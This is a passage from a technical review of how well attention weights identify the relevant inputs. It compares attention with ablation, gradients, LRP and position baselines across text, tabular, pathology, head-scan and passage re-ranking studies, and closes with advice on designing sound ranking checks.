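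Restricting the average to correct predictions can change the mix of classes. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 healthy patients correctly but only 50 of 100 ill patients, healthy patients make up about two thirds of the examples in the average. Computing a separate average for each class avoids this.

Tabular foundation models read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Choosing which rows to average over is a particular problem for these models because the label column already contains the answer in the labelled rows. *TabPFN-Wide* (2025) scores each feature by the attention between it and the label column, averaged over all rows, heads and layers, but acknowledges that attention can vary substantially across them. *TabOmics* (López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues, 2026) averages only over the rows whose labels the model has to predict.

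On synthetic tables, López-García and colleagues' model recovered the informative features about as well as TabPFN-Wide. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the labelled rows. In breast cancer data, their model's top-ranked genes included some from PAM50, the gene set that defines the cancer subtypes being predicted. They point out that this overlap shows agreement with how the labels are defined and is not independent biological evidence.

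### Averaged attention and salience in text

Averaging can give sensible results for text despite these problems. *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* traces attention back through the layers of a small transformer to the input words, rescales the results to sum to one in each text, and averages them for each word. In film reviews, words such as "painful" and "unsatisfying" scored highly, and common function words did not.

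The study then compared the averages with a dictionary in which volunteers had rated how pleasant or unpleasant words are. Very pleasant and very unpleasant words tended to have higher attention than neutral ones, both for 2,335 words from the reviews and for 660 words from spoken life stories. Gradient scores showed no clear pattern. The attention results support a broad trend over many words, but they don't establish that any particular word has the right rank. If a word occurred only once, its average was just that one score.

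Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, tested a global list by its effect on the classifier. They used a gradient score instead of attention because Bastings and colleagues had found it the most faithful method for finding planted words in BERT, a transformer text classifier. For each text, they kept the five highest word scores, set the rest to zero and scaled the resulting vector to length one.

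They scaled the lists because raw salience scores are not directly comparable between texts. The scaling creates a competition effect like the one in attention. A word that scores 3 beside a word that scores 4 is scaled to 0.6, while a word that scores 1 with no competitors stays at 1.

To find the words that most influenced a classifier of toxic comments, Ebert and colleagues averaged these numbers over all toxic training comments and took the ten words with the highest averages among those that occurred at least 20 times. A comment that doesn't contain a word counts as zero for that word, so the average ranks words in the same order as a sum and favours common ones. They compared this list with the ten words most strongly associated with the toxic label in the data, measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI), and with an existing list of terms for social groups. They inserted each word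 into 10,000 harmless comments and masked it wherever it occurred in toxic test comments.

| Word list | Rise in toxic probability when inserted | Fall when masked | Occurrences masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated salience | 0.41 | 0.34 | 475 |
| PMI with the toxic label | 0.31 | 0.22 | 279 |
| Terms for social groups | 0.06 | 0.12 | 55 |

The salience list had the largest effect in both tests, so it captured what the classifier responds to better than word statistics did. Neither test included a list made from attention weights. Ebert and colleagues say their method works with any salience score that reliably identifies the important words, but integrated gradients did poorly when they used it to look for patterns in film reviews, so attention weights would need to be tested separately.

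Their film review experiment also shows an alternative to a single global list. They took 2,500 reviews that a classifier had labelled negative and grouped them by their salient words. In one group, which held about 5% of the reviews, the top words were mostly numbers, and 98% of the group's reviews contained a rating such as "4 / 10". PMI missed this pattern because a number such as "3" occurs in both favourable and unfavourable reviews. The grouping ignores word order, so it can't find patterns that depend on that order.

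### Column rankings that don't use attention

*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of ranking the columns of a relational database, a set of linked tables. It does not test attention weights, although one of its two models is a transformer. Its results are still useful for choosing what to compare an attention ranking with.

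The simplest method, single-column ablation, replaces a column's values with its average or most common value and measures

score of column = average over rows of |original prediction − new prediction|

These scores don't have to sum to one, so a higher score for one column doesn't force lower scores for the others. Taking absolute values also prevents increases in some rows from cancelling decreases in others. Two more methods approximate the Shapley value, which averages a column's effect over many combinations of the other columns. The fourth, mask learning, searches for a small set of columns that preserves the predictions.

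Ablation and the two Shapley methods often gave similar rankings, and ablation was typically about nine times as fast as the quicker Shapley method. All four methods agreed less in classification than in predicting numerical values, so a classifier's attention ranking isn't necessarily wrong just because it differs from one of theirs.

Levi-Yosefi and colleagues also found that deletion tests can miss disagreements between rankings. In one task, mask learning and a Shapley method ranked noticeably different columns in the top fifth (similarity 0.68, where 1 means identical). Yet removing each method's top columns, or keeping only those, changed the predictions by similar amounts. An attention ranking could likewise do well in a deletion test and still rank the columns differently from ablation.

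## What top-k and ranking checks find when the relevant items are known

Some datasets include labels for the relevant items, so researchers can score an attention ranking directly. In most of these tests attention beats chance, but simple alternatives often beat attention. On head scans, one of those alternatives ranks the slices without using the image.

### Attention compared with scoring each item alone

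Early and colleagues trained attention pooling classifiers ten times on each of three datasets. The first has photographs divided into about 30 segments, which the classifier labels as containing one of 12 objects or none of them. The second has collections of about 30 handwritten digits, in four classes according to whether they contain an 8, a 9, both or neither. The third has the colon tissue images that Ilse and colleagues used. The classifiers labelled 81%, 97% and 83% of the test examples correctly, respectively.

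The researchers compared attention with several ranking methods that work with any classifier that accepts examples of different sizes. One runs the classifier on each item alone and ranks the items by the score for the class in question. Another ranks them by removal effect, and a third averages the single-item score and the removal effect. A more elaborate method, MILLI, runs the classifier on many groups of items and fits a linear model that predicts the class score from which items are present. It uses the single-item scores to set how often each item appears in a group and how much each group counts. The table gives NDCG@n.

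| Ranking | Photographs | Digits | Colon tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.692 |
| Score of the item alone | 0.801 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| Removal effect | 0.736 | 0.809 | 0.701 |
| Average of the two | 0.803 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| MILLI | 0.794 | 0.917 | 0.810 |

Attention came last on every dataset. It was close behind the single-item score on the digits but far behind on colon tissue. Removal effect also did poorly on colon tissue, probably because more than a quarter of the patches are decisive and deleting one leaves many others. MILLI did best on the digits, where the meaning of an 8 depends on whether there is also a 9. On colon tissue, where patches don't interact, MILLI used 1,000 groups per image and still did worse than running the classifier once on each patch.

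Attention does worse on this test partly because it ranks the items in the same order for every class. The test scores a separate ranking for each class and subtracts credit for items near the top that count against that class. In one collection with an 8 and a 9, attention correctly highlighted both digits, but the 8 is evidence against the class "a 9 and no 8", and an attention weight can't show that. The scores therefore measure both how well a method finds the decisive items and how well it identifies which class each one supports.

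Early and colleagues report no score for a random order. Under their version of NDCG@n, the expected score of a random order is the share of items that support the class minus the share that oppose it, so it varies by class. The gaps between the methods are therefore easier to interpret than a single score such as 0.717.

### Deletion scores near zero

The researchers also tested the whole ranking on the photographs and the digits with AOPC-R, the deletion measure on which a random order scores about zero. Attention scored 0.005 on the photographs and 0.002 on the digits, so its order seemed hardly better than random. The single-item score reached 0.302 and 0.164, respectively.

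If attention puts the right items at the top, disorder among the rest can't by itself produce a deletion score near zero. NDCG@n would not detect that disorder, because it counts only the first n ranks. Suppose an example has 30 items, three of them decisive, and the class score stays at 0.9 until all three are deleted, then falls to 0.1. If the ranking puts those three first, the average fall over 29 deletions is 0.74, whatever the order of the other 27. For random orders, the average is 0.19, so AOPC-R is about 0.56.

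A better explanation is that Early and colleagues averaged the deletion scores over classes. Suppose deleting the top digits lowers the probability of "both" from 0.9 to 0.3. The other three classes must then gain 0.6 between them, so the average change over the four classes is zero. If the outputs are probabilities, the same holds after every deletion:

(fall in class 1) + (fall in class 2) + (fall in class 3) + (fall in class 4) = 0

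Any ranking that is the same for every class therefore scores about zero on the digits, however good it is. On the photographs, the researchers averaged over only the true class and the "no object" class. Deleting the segments that show an object probably moves most of the probability lost by the true class to "no object", so the changes nearly cancel there too.

Attention also scored between 0.000 and 0.002 on four older datasets without item labels. Early and colleagues attribute these scores to the fact that attention cannot rank items separately for each class. The near-zero scores are therefore not evidence that attention ranks items wrongly, either at the top or lower down. A fairer test would delete items in attention order and record only the predicted class's score.

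### A good top and a disordered remainder

There is still reason to expect attention to rank the top of the list better than the rest. As shown earlier, the derivative of the class score with respect to item i's logit is aᵢ(cᵢ − s). If two items have the same cᵢ but weights of 0.1 and 0.0001, a small change in the second item's logit therefore has a thousandth of the effect. When two items both have tiny weights, their order hardly affects the prediction, so the loss provides little gradient to correct it. The scoring network is shared across all items, so it may still put these items in a sensible order.

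Bastings and colleagues found this weakness in a ranking based on gradients rather than attention. They planted two made-up words in comments that an LSTM classified as toxic or harmless, then compared two ways of turning a word's gradient into a single score. The two methods had similar precision at 2, at 0.56 and 0.60. But to find both planted words, a reader had to go down to rank 13 on average with the first method and rank 21 with the second. Someone who needs every relevant item should therefore check how far down the list the last one is.

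### Items that count for and against a class

*xMIL* compares how well rankings by attention and by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) separate supporting items from opposing ones. LRP divides the classifier's output among the items. At the attention layer, it treats the weights as constants and gives each item a share in proportion to its weighted vector. If the final classifier is linear and has no constant term, this share is exactly the item's contribution, aᵢcᵢ, so the experiment compares ranking by weight with ranking by contribution.

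The researchers labeled collections of handwritten digits using three rules. Two come from the CAR-MIL experiments, one involving 8s and 9s and the other involving pairs of consecutive digits. Under the third, the digits 4, 6 and 8 support the positive class, 5, 7 and 9 oppose it, and a collection is labeled by whichever side has more distinct digits. The score is the mean of two AUPRC values, one for finding supporting digits at the top of the ranking and one for finding opposing digits at the bottom. The table gives the average score for attention pooling over 30 repetitions.

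| Ranking | 8s and 9s | Digits for and against | Consecutive digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Attention weight | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Score of the item alone | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

In the task with digits for and against, attention was barely better than random, although the classifier was very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.97. Attention may still have ranked the digits that matter above the rest, because a ranking that separates the two groups perfectly can score below chance on this kind of test. Suppose a collection has four supporting, four opposing and four irrelevant items, and attention ranks the eight that matter first, in random order. On average, half of the top four are supporting items, but none of the bottom four are opposing ones. Precision averaged over the two ends is then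 0.25, while a random order would get 0.33.

Whether that criticism is fair depends on how the list is used. A list that mixes both kinds of evidence may be acceptable to a reader who wants to know where to look, but it will mislead one who takes the top items as support for the prediction. The single-item score avoids most of this problem but does worse on consecutive digits, where an item's relevance depends on the others. LRP did best on that task but scored only 0.77, perhaps partly because the classifiers hadn't fully learned the rule (their AUROC was 0.88).

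*xMIL* also reports deletion tests on real slides, for which the researchers had no record of the evidence for and against each label. They removed patches from the top of each ranking and recorded the classifier's score for slides it had labelled correctly. Lower numbers in the table mean the score fell faster.

| Ranking | Breast cancer spread | Type of lung cancer | HPV infection | TP53 mutation |
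|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Attention weight | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Score of the patch alone | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| LRP | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

These scores follow a single class, so they avoid the cancellation in Early and colleagues' test. Attention came close to the single-patch score only in detecting cancer that had spread, where a few patches can determine the label. It was almost useless for detecting HPV, a virus that causes some head and neck tumours. The signs of HPV in the tissue are subtle and vary between patients.

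The single-patch score can also be unreliable when a transformer mixes the patches. For one slide with an HPV infection, the transformer's prediction was close to zero, but every patch scored between 0.95 and 0.97 when the researchers ran the classifier on it alone. A classifier trained on slides with thousands of patches may give meaningless output for a slide with only one.

### Why attention finds tumours in one dataset and not in another

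In pathology, attention pooling has ranked patches very well on some slides and no better than chance on others. *SGPMIL* (Lolos, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2025) compared eight attention methods with experts' annotations on two sets of breast cancer slides. *Sm* (Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues, 2024) tested ten methods on CAMELYON16, PANDA (a set of prostate biopsies), and head CT scans with and without bleeding. The table gives the AUROC for ordinary attention pooling.

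| Study | Dataset | AUROC for relevant items |
|---|---|---|
| Lolos and colleagues | CAMELYON16 | 0.910 |
| Lolos and colleagues | BRACS | 0.560 |
| Castro-Macías and colleagues | CAMELYON16 | 0.819 |
| Castro-Macías and colleagues | PANDA | 0.768 |
| Castro-Macías and colleagues | Head scans | 0.806 |

Lolos and colleagues describe the BRACS result as chance level but don't explain it. Their other results rule out two simple explanations.

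On BRACS, every method received patch vectors from the same image network, but TransMIL's attention reached an AUROC of 0.852 and the researchers' own method reached 0.899. The patch vectors therefore don't explain attention's lower score. They contain enough information to find the relevant patches, but ordinary attention pooling didn't use it.

The softmax is not a sufficient explanation either. Lolos and colleagues suspected that it limits attention weights, because weights that must sum to one can't all be high. Their method uses a sigmoid, which lets many patches have high weights at once. But an older method with softmax weights reached 0.832 on BRACS. On CAMELYON16, replacing the softmax with a sigmoid raised the patch AUROC from 0.821 to 0.970 in one version of their model and lowered it from 0.953 to 0.822 in another.

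The difference between the labels is a more likely cause. In CAMELYON16, the outlined tumour patches decide the label. In this version of BRACS, the classifier has to tell benign, atypical and malignant slides apart. A patch can then help by ruling out one of the classes, but the attention weights give a single order for all three. The classifier may also be able to separate the classes using tissue outside the annotated areas. Two tests of this explanation would be to report the AUROC separately for each class of slide and to rank the patches by their contribution to the malignant class. If contributions ranked the annotated patches highly and attention weights did not, the cause would be the use of one order for every class.

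The comparison also shows that a good result on one dataset doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Ordinary attention beat TransMIL on CAMELYON16 (0.910 to 0.803) but lost to it on BRACS (0.560 to 0.852).

The two studies' results for CAMELYON16 differ by 0.09, although both used the same type of classifier. Some of the difference may be due to chance. Castro-Macías and colleagues trained the classifier five times, and the patch AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.074, so a 95% interval for the mean runs from about 0.73 to 0.91, which just includes the other study's result. The studies also trained their classifiers differently.

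Slide classification performance also predicted patch ranking poorly within a single study. In *Sm*, a method called CAMIL classified the CAMELYON16 slides best, with an AUROC of 0.984, but its patch AUROC was 0.742. Ordinary attention classified the slides less well (0.956) but ranked the patches better (0.819). Another method, GTP, ranked patches worse than chance, with a patch AUROC of 0.442.

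The new method in *Sm* makes the vectors of neighbouring items more alike before the attention layer scores them, on the assumption that neighbours usually have the same label. This raised the patch AUROC from 0.819 to 0.960 on CAMELYON16 and from 0.768 to 0.799 on PANDA. On head scans it made almost no difference, at 0.798 compared with 0.806. The study doesn't include a ranking based on position alone, so it's unclear how good a score of about 0.8 is on head scans.

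### A ranking of head scans that ignores the image

Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026) added that baseline in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification*. They used 21,744 head CT scans, each with 20 to 60 slices, and trained classifiers to detect bleeding using one label per scan. Experts had also labelled every slice, so the researchers could test the slice rankings. For each scan with bleeding, they measured the ranking's AUROC and AUPRC and the share of total attention on slices with bleeding. They averaged the results over scans, then over three splits of the data.

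The "bell curve" in the table is this position baseline, centred on the middle slice, and "smooth attention" is the method from *Sm*.

| Weights | Attention on slices with bleeding | Slice AUROC | Slice AUPRC | Scan classification AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (mean pooling) | 0.359 | 0.500 | 0.359 | 0.920 |
| Ordinary attention | 0.547 | 0.736 | 0.634 | 0.919 |
| TransMIL | 0.435 | 0.792 | 0.659 | 0.925 |
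| Smooth attention | 0.509 | 0.831 | 0.713 | 0.925 |
| Bell curve | 0.701 | 0.850 | 0.710 | not applicable |

All three learned methods ranked slices much better than chance, but none beat the bell curve on AUROC. Harvey and colleagues state that none beat it on AUPRC either, although smooth attention is ahead by 0.003 in their table. Both AUPRC values have a standard deviation of 0.007, so the two rankings are effectively tied.

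The first column depends on how concentrated the weights are as well as on their order. TransMIL ranked the slices better than ordinary attention but put less of its total attention on slices with bleeding. A narrower bell curve would change that share without changing the slice ranking. AUROC and AUPRC are therefore better for comparing rankings.

Mean pooling classified scans about as well as the attention methods, even though it gives every slice the same weight and so cannot rank them. High accuracy on this task is therefore not evidence that a classifier has found the relevant slices.

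To study why averaging works so well, Harvey and colleagues generated artificial scans in which 12 neighbouring slices carry the signal. In those slices, one of 768 features has its average raised by half a standard deviation, and all other values are random. No single slice is convincing, but 12 together are. A scorer that knew which feature to use but saw only one slice at a time would have a slice AUROC of about 0.64, because a relevant slice would outscore an irrelevant one with probability

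Φ(0.5/√2) ≈ 0.64

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A low score for ordinary attention can therefore reflect how little a single item reveals, even if the scoring network is as good as possible. In principle, methods that combine neighbouring slices can do better. But with 10,000 training scans, TransMIL and smooth attention classified these artificial scans hardly better than mean pooling, and clearly worse than the best possible classifier.

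The bell curve had one advantage in information over the learned methods, because Harvey and colleagues centred it on the middle slice after a brief look at the slice labels, which the attention layers never received. The baseline is still fair, since an analyst could easily guess without the labels that bleeding is less common at the ends of a head scan.

The result also doesn't prove that attention learned only position. A network that processes one slice at a time can often infer the slice's height in the head from the anatomy, so learned attention may combine position with signs of bleeding. One test is to compare pairs of slices at equal distances above and below the middle, with bleeding in only one slice of each pair. The bell curve gives both slices the same weight, so it would score exactly 0.5. An attention ranking that scored well above 0.5 would contain information that distance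 from the middle doesn't provide.

### Planted words and precision at k

Expert labels can't show what the classifier used, which is why Bastings and colleagues planted words that determine the label. Their 2021 protocol has six steps:

1. Choose the kind of rule that a classifier might learn, such as "this word decides the label".
2. Copy some of the real texts, insert made-up words at random positions and set each label by the rule. Add these copies to the original training data, and build a separate test set in which every text follows the rule.
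3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data, and check that both do about equally well on ordinary test texts.
4. Check that the first classifier gets nearly all the planted test texts right and that the second only guesses.
5. Rank the words of each planted text with every method under test.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted words.

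The fourth step justifies using the planted words as relevance labels, because it shows that nothing else in the texts reveals the label.

The researchers used three rules to determine labels. In the simplest, a single word determines the label. In the second, that word counts only if another special word is present. In the third, two words always appear together and their order determines the label. For the two-word rules, they also inserted one of the words alone into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the classifier couldn't rely on that word alone. They set k to the number of planted words, so a method that always finds one of two words has a precision of 0.5. In a short film review of about 20 words, a random ranking has a precision of about 0.05 for one planted word and 0.1 for two. In the longer IMDB reviews, the corresponding values are about a tenth as large.

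Bastings and colleagues tested gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LIME, but not attention. They mention a 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues, mainly about images, that includes an experiment on whether attention highlights words known to be associated with the label.

Their results still show why attention would need its own test for each type of network. Ranking words by gradient length had a precision of at least 0.99 on seven of nine combinations of dataset and rule with BERT, but only about 0.5 on most of them with an LSTM. With the LSTM, gradient × input found every planted word when the word counted on its own, but its precision on IMDB fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the word counted only if another was present. Good precision for one network and one simple rule is therefore weak evidence of good precision in other cases. Each figure also comes from a single trained classifier,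 so the results don't show how much precision would change with retraining.

Applying the protocol to attention would only require using the ordinary attention weights in the fifth step. Precision could be low because an earlier layer had moved the planted word's information into another word's vector, but the ranking would still be wrong for a reader, who sees only the words.

### Word position and human highlights

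Some datasets record which words people consider decisive, but agreement with those words may be weak evidence for an attention ranking. On the SNLI task of deciding how the second sentence of a pair relates to the first, Tongloy and colleagues compared people's choices with the evidence from their transformer without the softmax, which divides each prediction exactly among the words. Its top words were closer to people's choices than an ordinary transformer's, but simple rankings by word position, which need no model, were closer still.

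The order of the text probably explains this. The second sentence comes last and often ends with the word that determines the answer. The premise "A woman working long hours" contradicts "A woman is sleeping" because of "sleeping", and it leaves open whether "A woman is working in a factory" because of "factory". An attention layer could match many human choices by giving more weight to the end of the input, even if it had learned nothing about how the two sentences relate.

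In Tongloy and colleagues' own transformer, the attention weights agreed with human judgement about as well as the model's exact division did, but they explained the model's answers less well. Two rankings can therefore agree equally well with human judgement even when one reflects the model better.

### How to design a sound check

These studies suggest a procedure for testing whether an attention ranking finds the relevant items. The procedure needs relevance labels for at least a sample of examples that were not used to train the classifier or choose its settings.

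The first step is to fix the measure and k before looking at any rankings. Suppose each example has four relevant items. Method A ranks them 1st, 8th, 9th and 10th, and method B ranks them 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th. A has the higher precision at k = 1 (1 against 0), but B has the higher precision at k = 5 (0.8 against 0.2), so someone who chose k afterwards could favour either method. The intended use should determine k. If a pathologist will inspect ten patches per slide, k should be 10. Thresholds raise the same problem. Lolos and colleagues report each method's best patch accuracy over a range of thresholds, while Castro-Macías and colleagues chose thresholds for their F1 scores on separate validation data, which is safer.

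Next, the analyst should score each example separately and then average the scores, as Harvey and colleagues did. Pooling the items of all examples makes the result depend on example size as well as ranking quality. Suppose one example has three items with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another has ten, with one weight of 0.19 and nine of 0.09. If the highest-weighted item in each example is the only relevant one, both rankings are perfect. But the pooled AUROC is 0.91, because two irrelevant items in the small example have higher weights than the relevant item in the large one.

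The chance level should appear beside every score. For precision at k, it is the share of relevant items, averaged over the examples. For an unfamiliar measure, such as the NDCG@n with negative credit, shuffling each ranking many times gives the chance level. An AUPRC of 0.634 is much less impressive when 36% of the items are relevant, as in the head scans, than it would be on slides where 1% of the patches show tumour.

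A random order is a weak baseline, so the comparison should also include rankings that use obvious regularities in the data. For scans, the analyst can rank slices by their distance from the middle, or by how often slices at the same height were relevant in other labelled scans. For text, first-to-last and last-to-first orders are quick to compute.

A frequency baseline tests whether attention is just picking out unusual items. For text, this means ranking words from rarest to most common in the training data. For image patches, it means sorting them into types and ranking the rarest types first. On a slide that is mostly healthy tissue, tumour patches may be rare enough for this to work well, and an attention ranking that did no better would add nothing. None of the tables above includes such a baseline, so it is unclear how much of attention's success on CAMELYON16 comes from finding unusual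 tissue. The model's score for each item alone is also worth including, since it takes only one run per item and beat attention in every comparison by Early and colleagues.

The analyst should train the classifier several times, from different random starting points and preferably with several settings. Haab and colleagues found that equally accurate runs can produce anything from a nearly perfect ranking to one much worse than chance, so the report should give the mean, standard deviation and worst run. For ordinary attention on CAMELYON16, the standard deviation is 0.074, so five runs are too few to reliably detect an improvement of a few hundredths. If users will get rankings from only one trained classifier, the spread between runs matters more to them than the mean.

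Finally, a deletion test shows whether the classifier used the items that attention ranked highly. For each example, the analyst deletes the top k items, runs the whole classifier again and records the change in the score of the originally predicted class. Deleting k random items gives the chance level, and deleting the top k items from the position and frequency rankings gives stricter comparisons. On the head scans, the analyst would delete the 12 slices with the highest attention in one run and the 12 middle slices in another.

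If deleting the attention-ranked slices lowers the score more than deleting the middle slices, the ranking contains information about this classifier that position alone doesn't supply. If both deletions lower the score equally, the attention ranking may still find bleeding, but this result is no reason to prefer it to the middle slices. If attention agrees well with the relevance labels but deleting its top items changes nothing, the analyst should run the classifier again on only those items. The prediction depends on something the ranking missed if it changes in this second test; otherwise, the top items and the remaining items each contain enough evidence for it.

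## Is relevance to the classifier's label the relevance that is wanted?

A ranking can accurately reflect how a classifier uses its inputs and still be wrong for a new purpose, because the classifier was trained to predict something else. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to predict which patients will die within a month, and a doctor then ranks the treatments in each record by attention to find harmful ones. Morphine may rank near the top because doctors often give it to dying patients. The ranking is faithful because the classifier does use morphine to make its predictions, but it doesn't show that morphine caused any of the deaths.

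The risk depends on how close relevance to the label is to the relevance that is wanted. The two are nearly the same when attention weights from a model that answers questions from passages are used to rank those passages, but much further apart when weights from a model of gene activity are used to map which genes regulate which.

### Passages that help a model answer

Many question-answering systems have a retriever, which picks passages from a large source such as Wikipedia, and a reader, which writes an answer from them. Training a retriever normally requires a record of which passages are relevant to which questions. *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) used the reader's attention in place of that record.

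A common alternative is to count a passage as relevant if it contains the answer. Izacard and Grave show the weakness of this rule with the question "where was Ada Lovelace born?" A sentence about her death in London contains the right answer, London, but doesn't mention her birth.

Like LiT5-Score, their reader encodes each passage separately, together with the question, and its decoder attends to all of them while generating the answer. When it generates the first token, every attention head in every layer gives each input token an attention logit. The passage's score is the average of these logits:

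score of passage = average logit over its tokens, all layers and all heads

The score is an average, so a passage doesn't score higher just because it is long. But its score still depends on which other passages are present, because the decoder's later layers use information from those passages that its earlier layers have already processed.

The researchers compared several ways of combining the logits by training a retriever on each. With the plain average, the retriever put a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 76.4% of questions. This fell to 72.5% when they took only the highest logit in each passage, and to 75.3% when they averaged over all the answer's tokens instead of using the first. Other changes to how they combined layers and heads changed the figure by less than one percentage point.

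They also tested the attention ranking itself. With 100 passages per question, the reader's answer exactly matched the reference answer 48.2% of the time. With only the ten passages that attention ranked highest, the figure was 46.8%, compared with 42.9% for the retriever's own top ten. This test suits the purpose well because a passage is useful to the system if it helps the reader answer, and the reader was trained to answer questions.

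Izacard and Grave converted both the attention scores and the retriever's scores into shares with a softmax, then trained the retriever to match the attention shares. They used the new retriever to find better passages, retrained the reader on these and repeated the process. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the initial retriever's top 20 passages contained an answer for 59.3% of questions. This rose to 80.4% after two rounds, and a third brought no further gain. With a much worse initial retriever, the figure rose from 4.8% to 67.8% after three rounds. Attention can only rank the passages that the retriever supplies, so a poor starting set limits what the retriever can learn from it.

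### Training to answer and training to rank

Tamber and colleagues skipped the retriever and ranked passages by the scaled attention of LiT5-Score, a model trained only to answer questions. Their input repeats the question before each passage, so they set the question tokens' scores to zero, which improved the ranking.

They also trained LiT5-Distill, a model with a similar design, to reproduce rankings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Comparing the two models gives a rough idea of how much worse a model ranks when it is trained on answers instead of rankings. The table shows average NDCG@10 on six question-answering collections from BEIR, a group of public search tests.

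| Ranking | 220 million parameters | 770 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, the starting order | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| LiT5-Score, trained to answer | 0.524 | 0.553 |
| LiT5-Distill, trained to rank | 0.555 | 0.586 |

LiT5-Score achieved about two thirds of LiT5-Distill's improvement over BM25 at the smaller model size and nearly three quarters at the larger. LiT5-Distill also outperformed LiT5-Score in 11 of 12 comparisons on web search tests. The two models were also trained on different data, so the gap isn't due only to the difference in tasks.

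Tamber and colleagues tested LiT5-Score only on BEIR collections that involve answering questions, because they designed it for that task. Other collections define relevance differently. In ArguAna, for example, the query is an argument and the relevant text is its best counterargument. Even LiT5-Distill scored lower there than BM25, with 0.321 and 0.367 at its two sizes against BM25's 0.397, so a model that has learned to look for answers can evidently be poor at finding counterarguments.

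### Removing a language model's habits from its attention

Later work ranks documents with general language models not trained for the particular search task. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, put all the documents into one prompt, followed by the query. Their method, in-context re-ranking (ICR), sums the attention each document's tokens receive from the query's tokens across all heads and layers, and averages over the query's tokens.

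These raw scores reflect habits that have nothing to do with the query. Chen and colleagues found that documents at the beginning and end of the prompt received extra attention, as did titles, names and punctuation. To correct for this, they ran the model again with "N/A" as the query and subtracted the result:

corrected score = attention with the real query − attention with "N/A"

Suppose document A scores 0.30 with the real query and 0.28 with "N/A", while document B scores 0.20 and 0.10. A has the higher raw score, but subtracting the "N/A" scores leaves A with 0.02 and B with 0.10, so B ranks first. ICR also drops tokens whose corrected scores are unusually low for their document. The second run, with "N/A", adds only about 30% to the computing time because the model can reuse its computations for the documents.

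The next table shows how much each part of the method contributed with Llama-3.1-8B. The scores are NDCG@10 for SciFact (scientific claims) and FiQA (financial questions), and recall at 5 for MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document.

| Version | SciFact | FiQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ICR | 0.761 | 0.381 | 0.559 | 0.726 |
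| Without the "N/A" correction | 0.713 | 0.288 | 0.521 | 0.644 |
| Attention from the last query token only | 0.682 | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.526 |
| Without either | 0.609 | 0.201 | 0.411 | 0.503 |

ICR did especially well at checking facts, where a document that contradicts a claim is as relevant as one that supports it. For the false claim that Krzysztof Kieślowski directed *Night of the Living Dead*, ICR's top result was the passage naming the real director, George Romero. RankGPT, which has the language model write out a ranking, put that passage 28th, and its top result was a passage about a film that Kieślowski did direct.

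But ICR still favours documents that merely repeat the query's words. Chen and colleagues say this is a main reason it did poorly on DBPedia-Entity, a test of searching for people, places and things, where it scored 0.353 and RankGPT scored 0.414.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, kept the "N/A" correction but used only the 1–2% of attention heads that best find relevant text. They chose these heads by taking questions with known relevant documents and measuring how much of each head's attention went from the question to those documents. Fewer than 100 such questions can be enough. Unlike AT2, which relies on the effects of deletions, this method uses relevance labels to decide which heads matter. *Where Relevance Emerges* (2026) examines whether all layers contribute equally to ICR's rankings.

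To check that the model relies on the chosen heads, they also switched off the top 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3% of all its heads. The model almost completely lost its ability to find a planted fact in a long text. Switching off 32 heads that an older method had selected for copying words did much less damage.

Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *ReAttn*, add two more corrections to either method, without any training. The first reduces the scores of query words that appear in many of the candidate documents. With N candidates, of which n contain the word, they multiply its score by

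log((N + 1)/(n + 1)) / log(N + 1)

With 200 candidates, this is 0.87 for a query word found in one document, 0.43 for a word found in 20 and 0 for a word found in all of them. The second correction slightly lowers the score of a document whose attention falls on only a few tokens and raises the score of one whose attention is more spread out. This could lower the rank of a document that answers the query with a single name, although average results improved.

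The table gives the average NDCG@10 over eleven BEIR collections, calculated from the scores that Tian and colleagues report for each. The averages they report differ from these by up to 0.004.

| Ranking | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, the starting order | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| RankGPT | 0.390 | 0.463 | 0.436 |
| ICR | 0.465 | 0.485 | 0.430 |
| ICR with ReAttn | 0.471 | 0.489 | 0.441 |
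| Selected heads (QRhead) | 0.486 | 0.500 | 0.442 |
| QRhead with ReAttn | 0.495 | 0.510 | 0.453 |

ReAttn improved every average, but by no more than about 0.01. Choosing heads helped more in the two Llama models. Neither method fully removed the preference for repeated words. On DBPedia-Entity with Llama-3.1-8B, the two corrections together reached 0.386, below RankGPT's 0.429. Attention also loses its overall lead in the larger 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, where Zhang and colleagues report averages of 0.471 for ICR, 0.501 for the selected heads and 0.519 for RankGPT.

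### What carries over to classifiers

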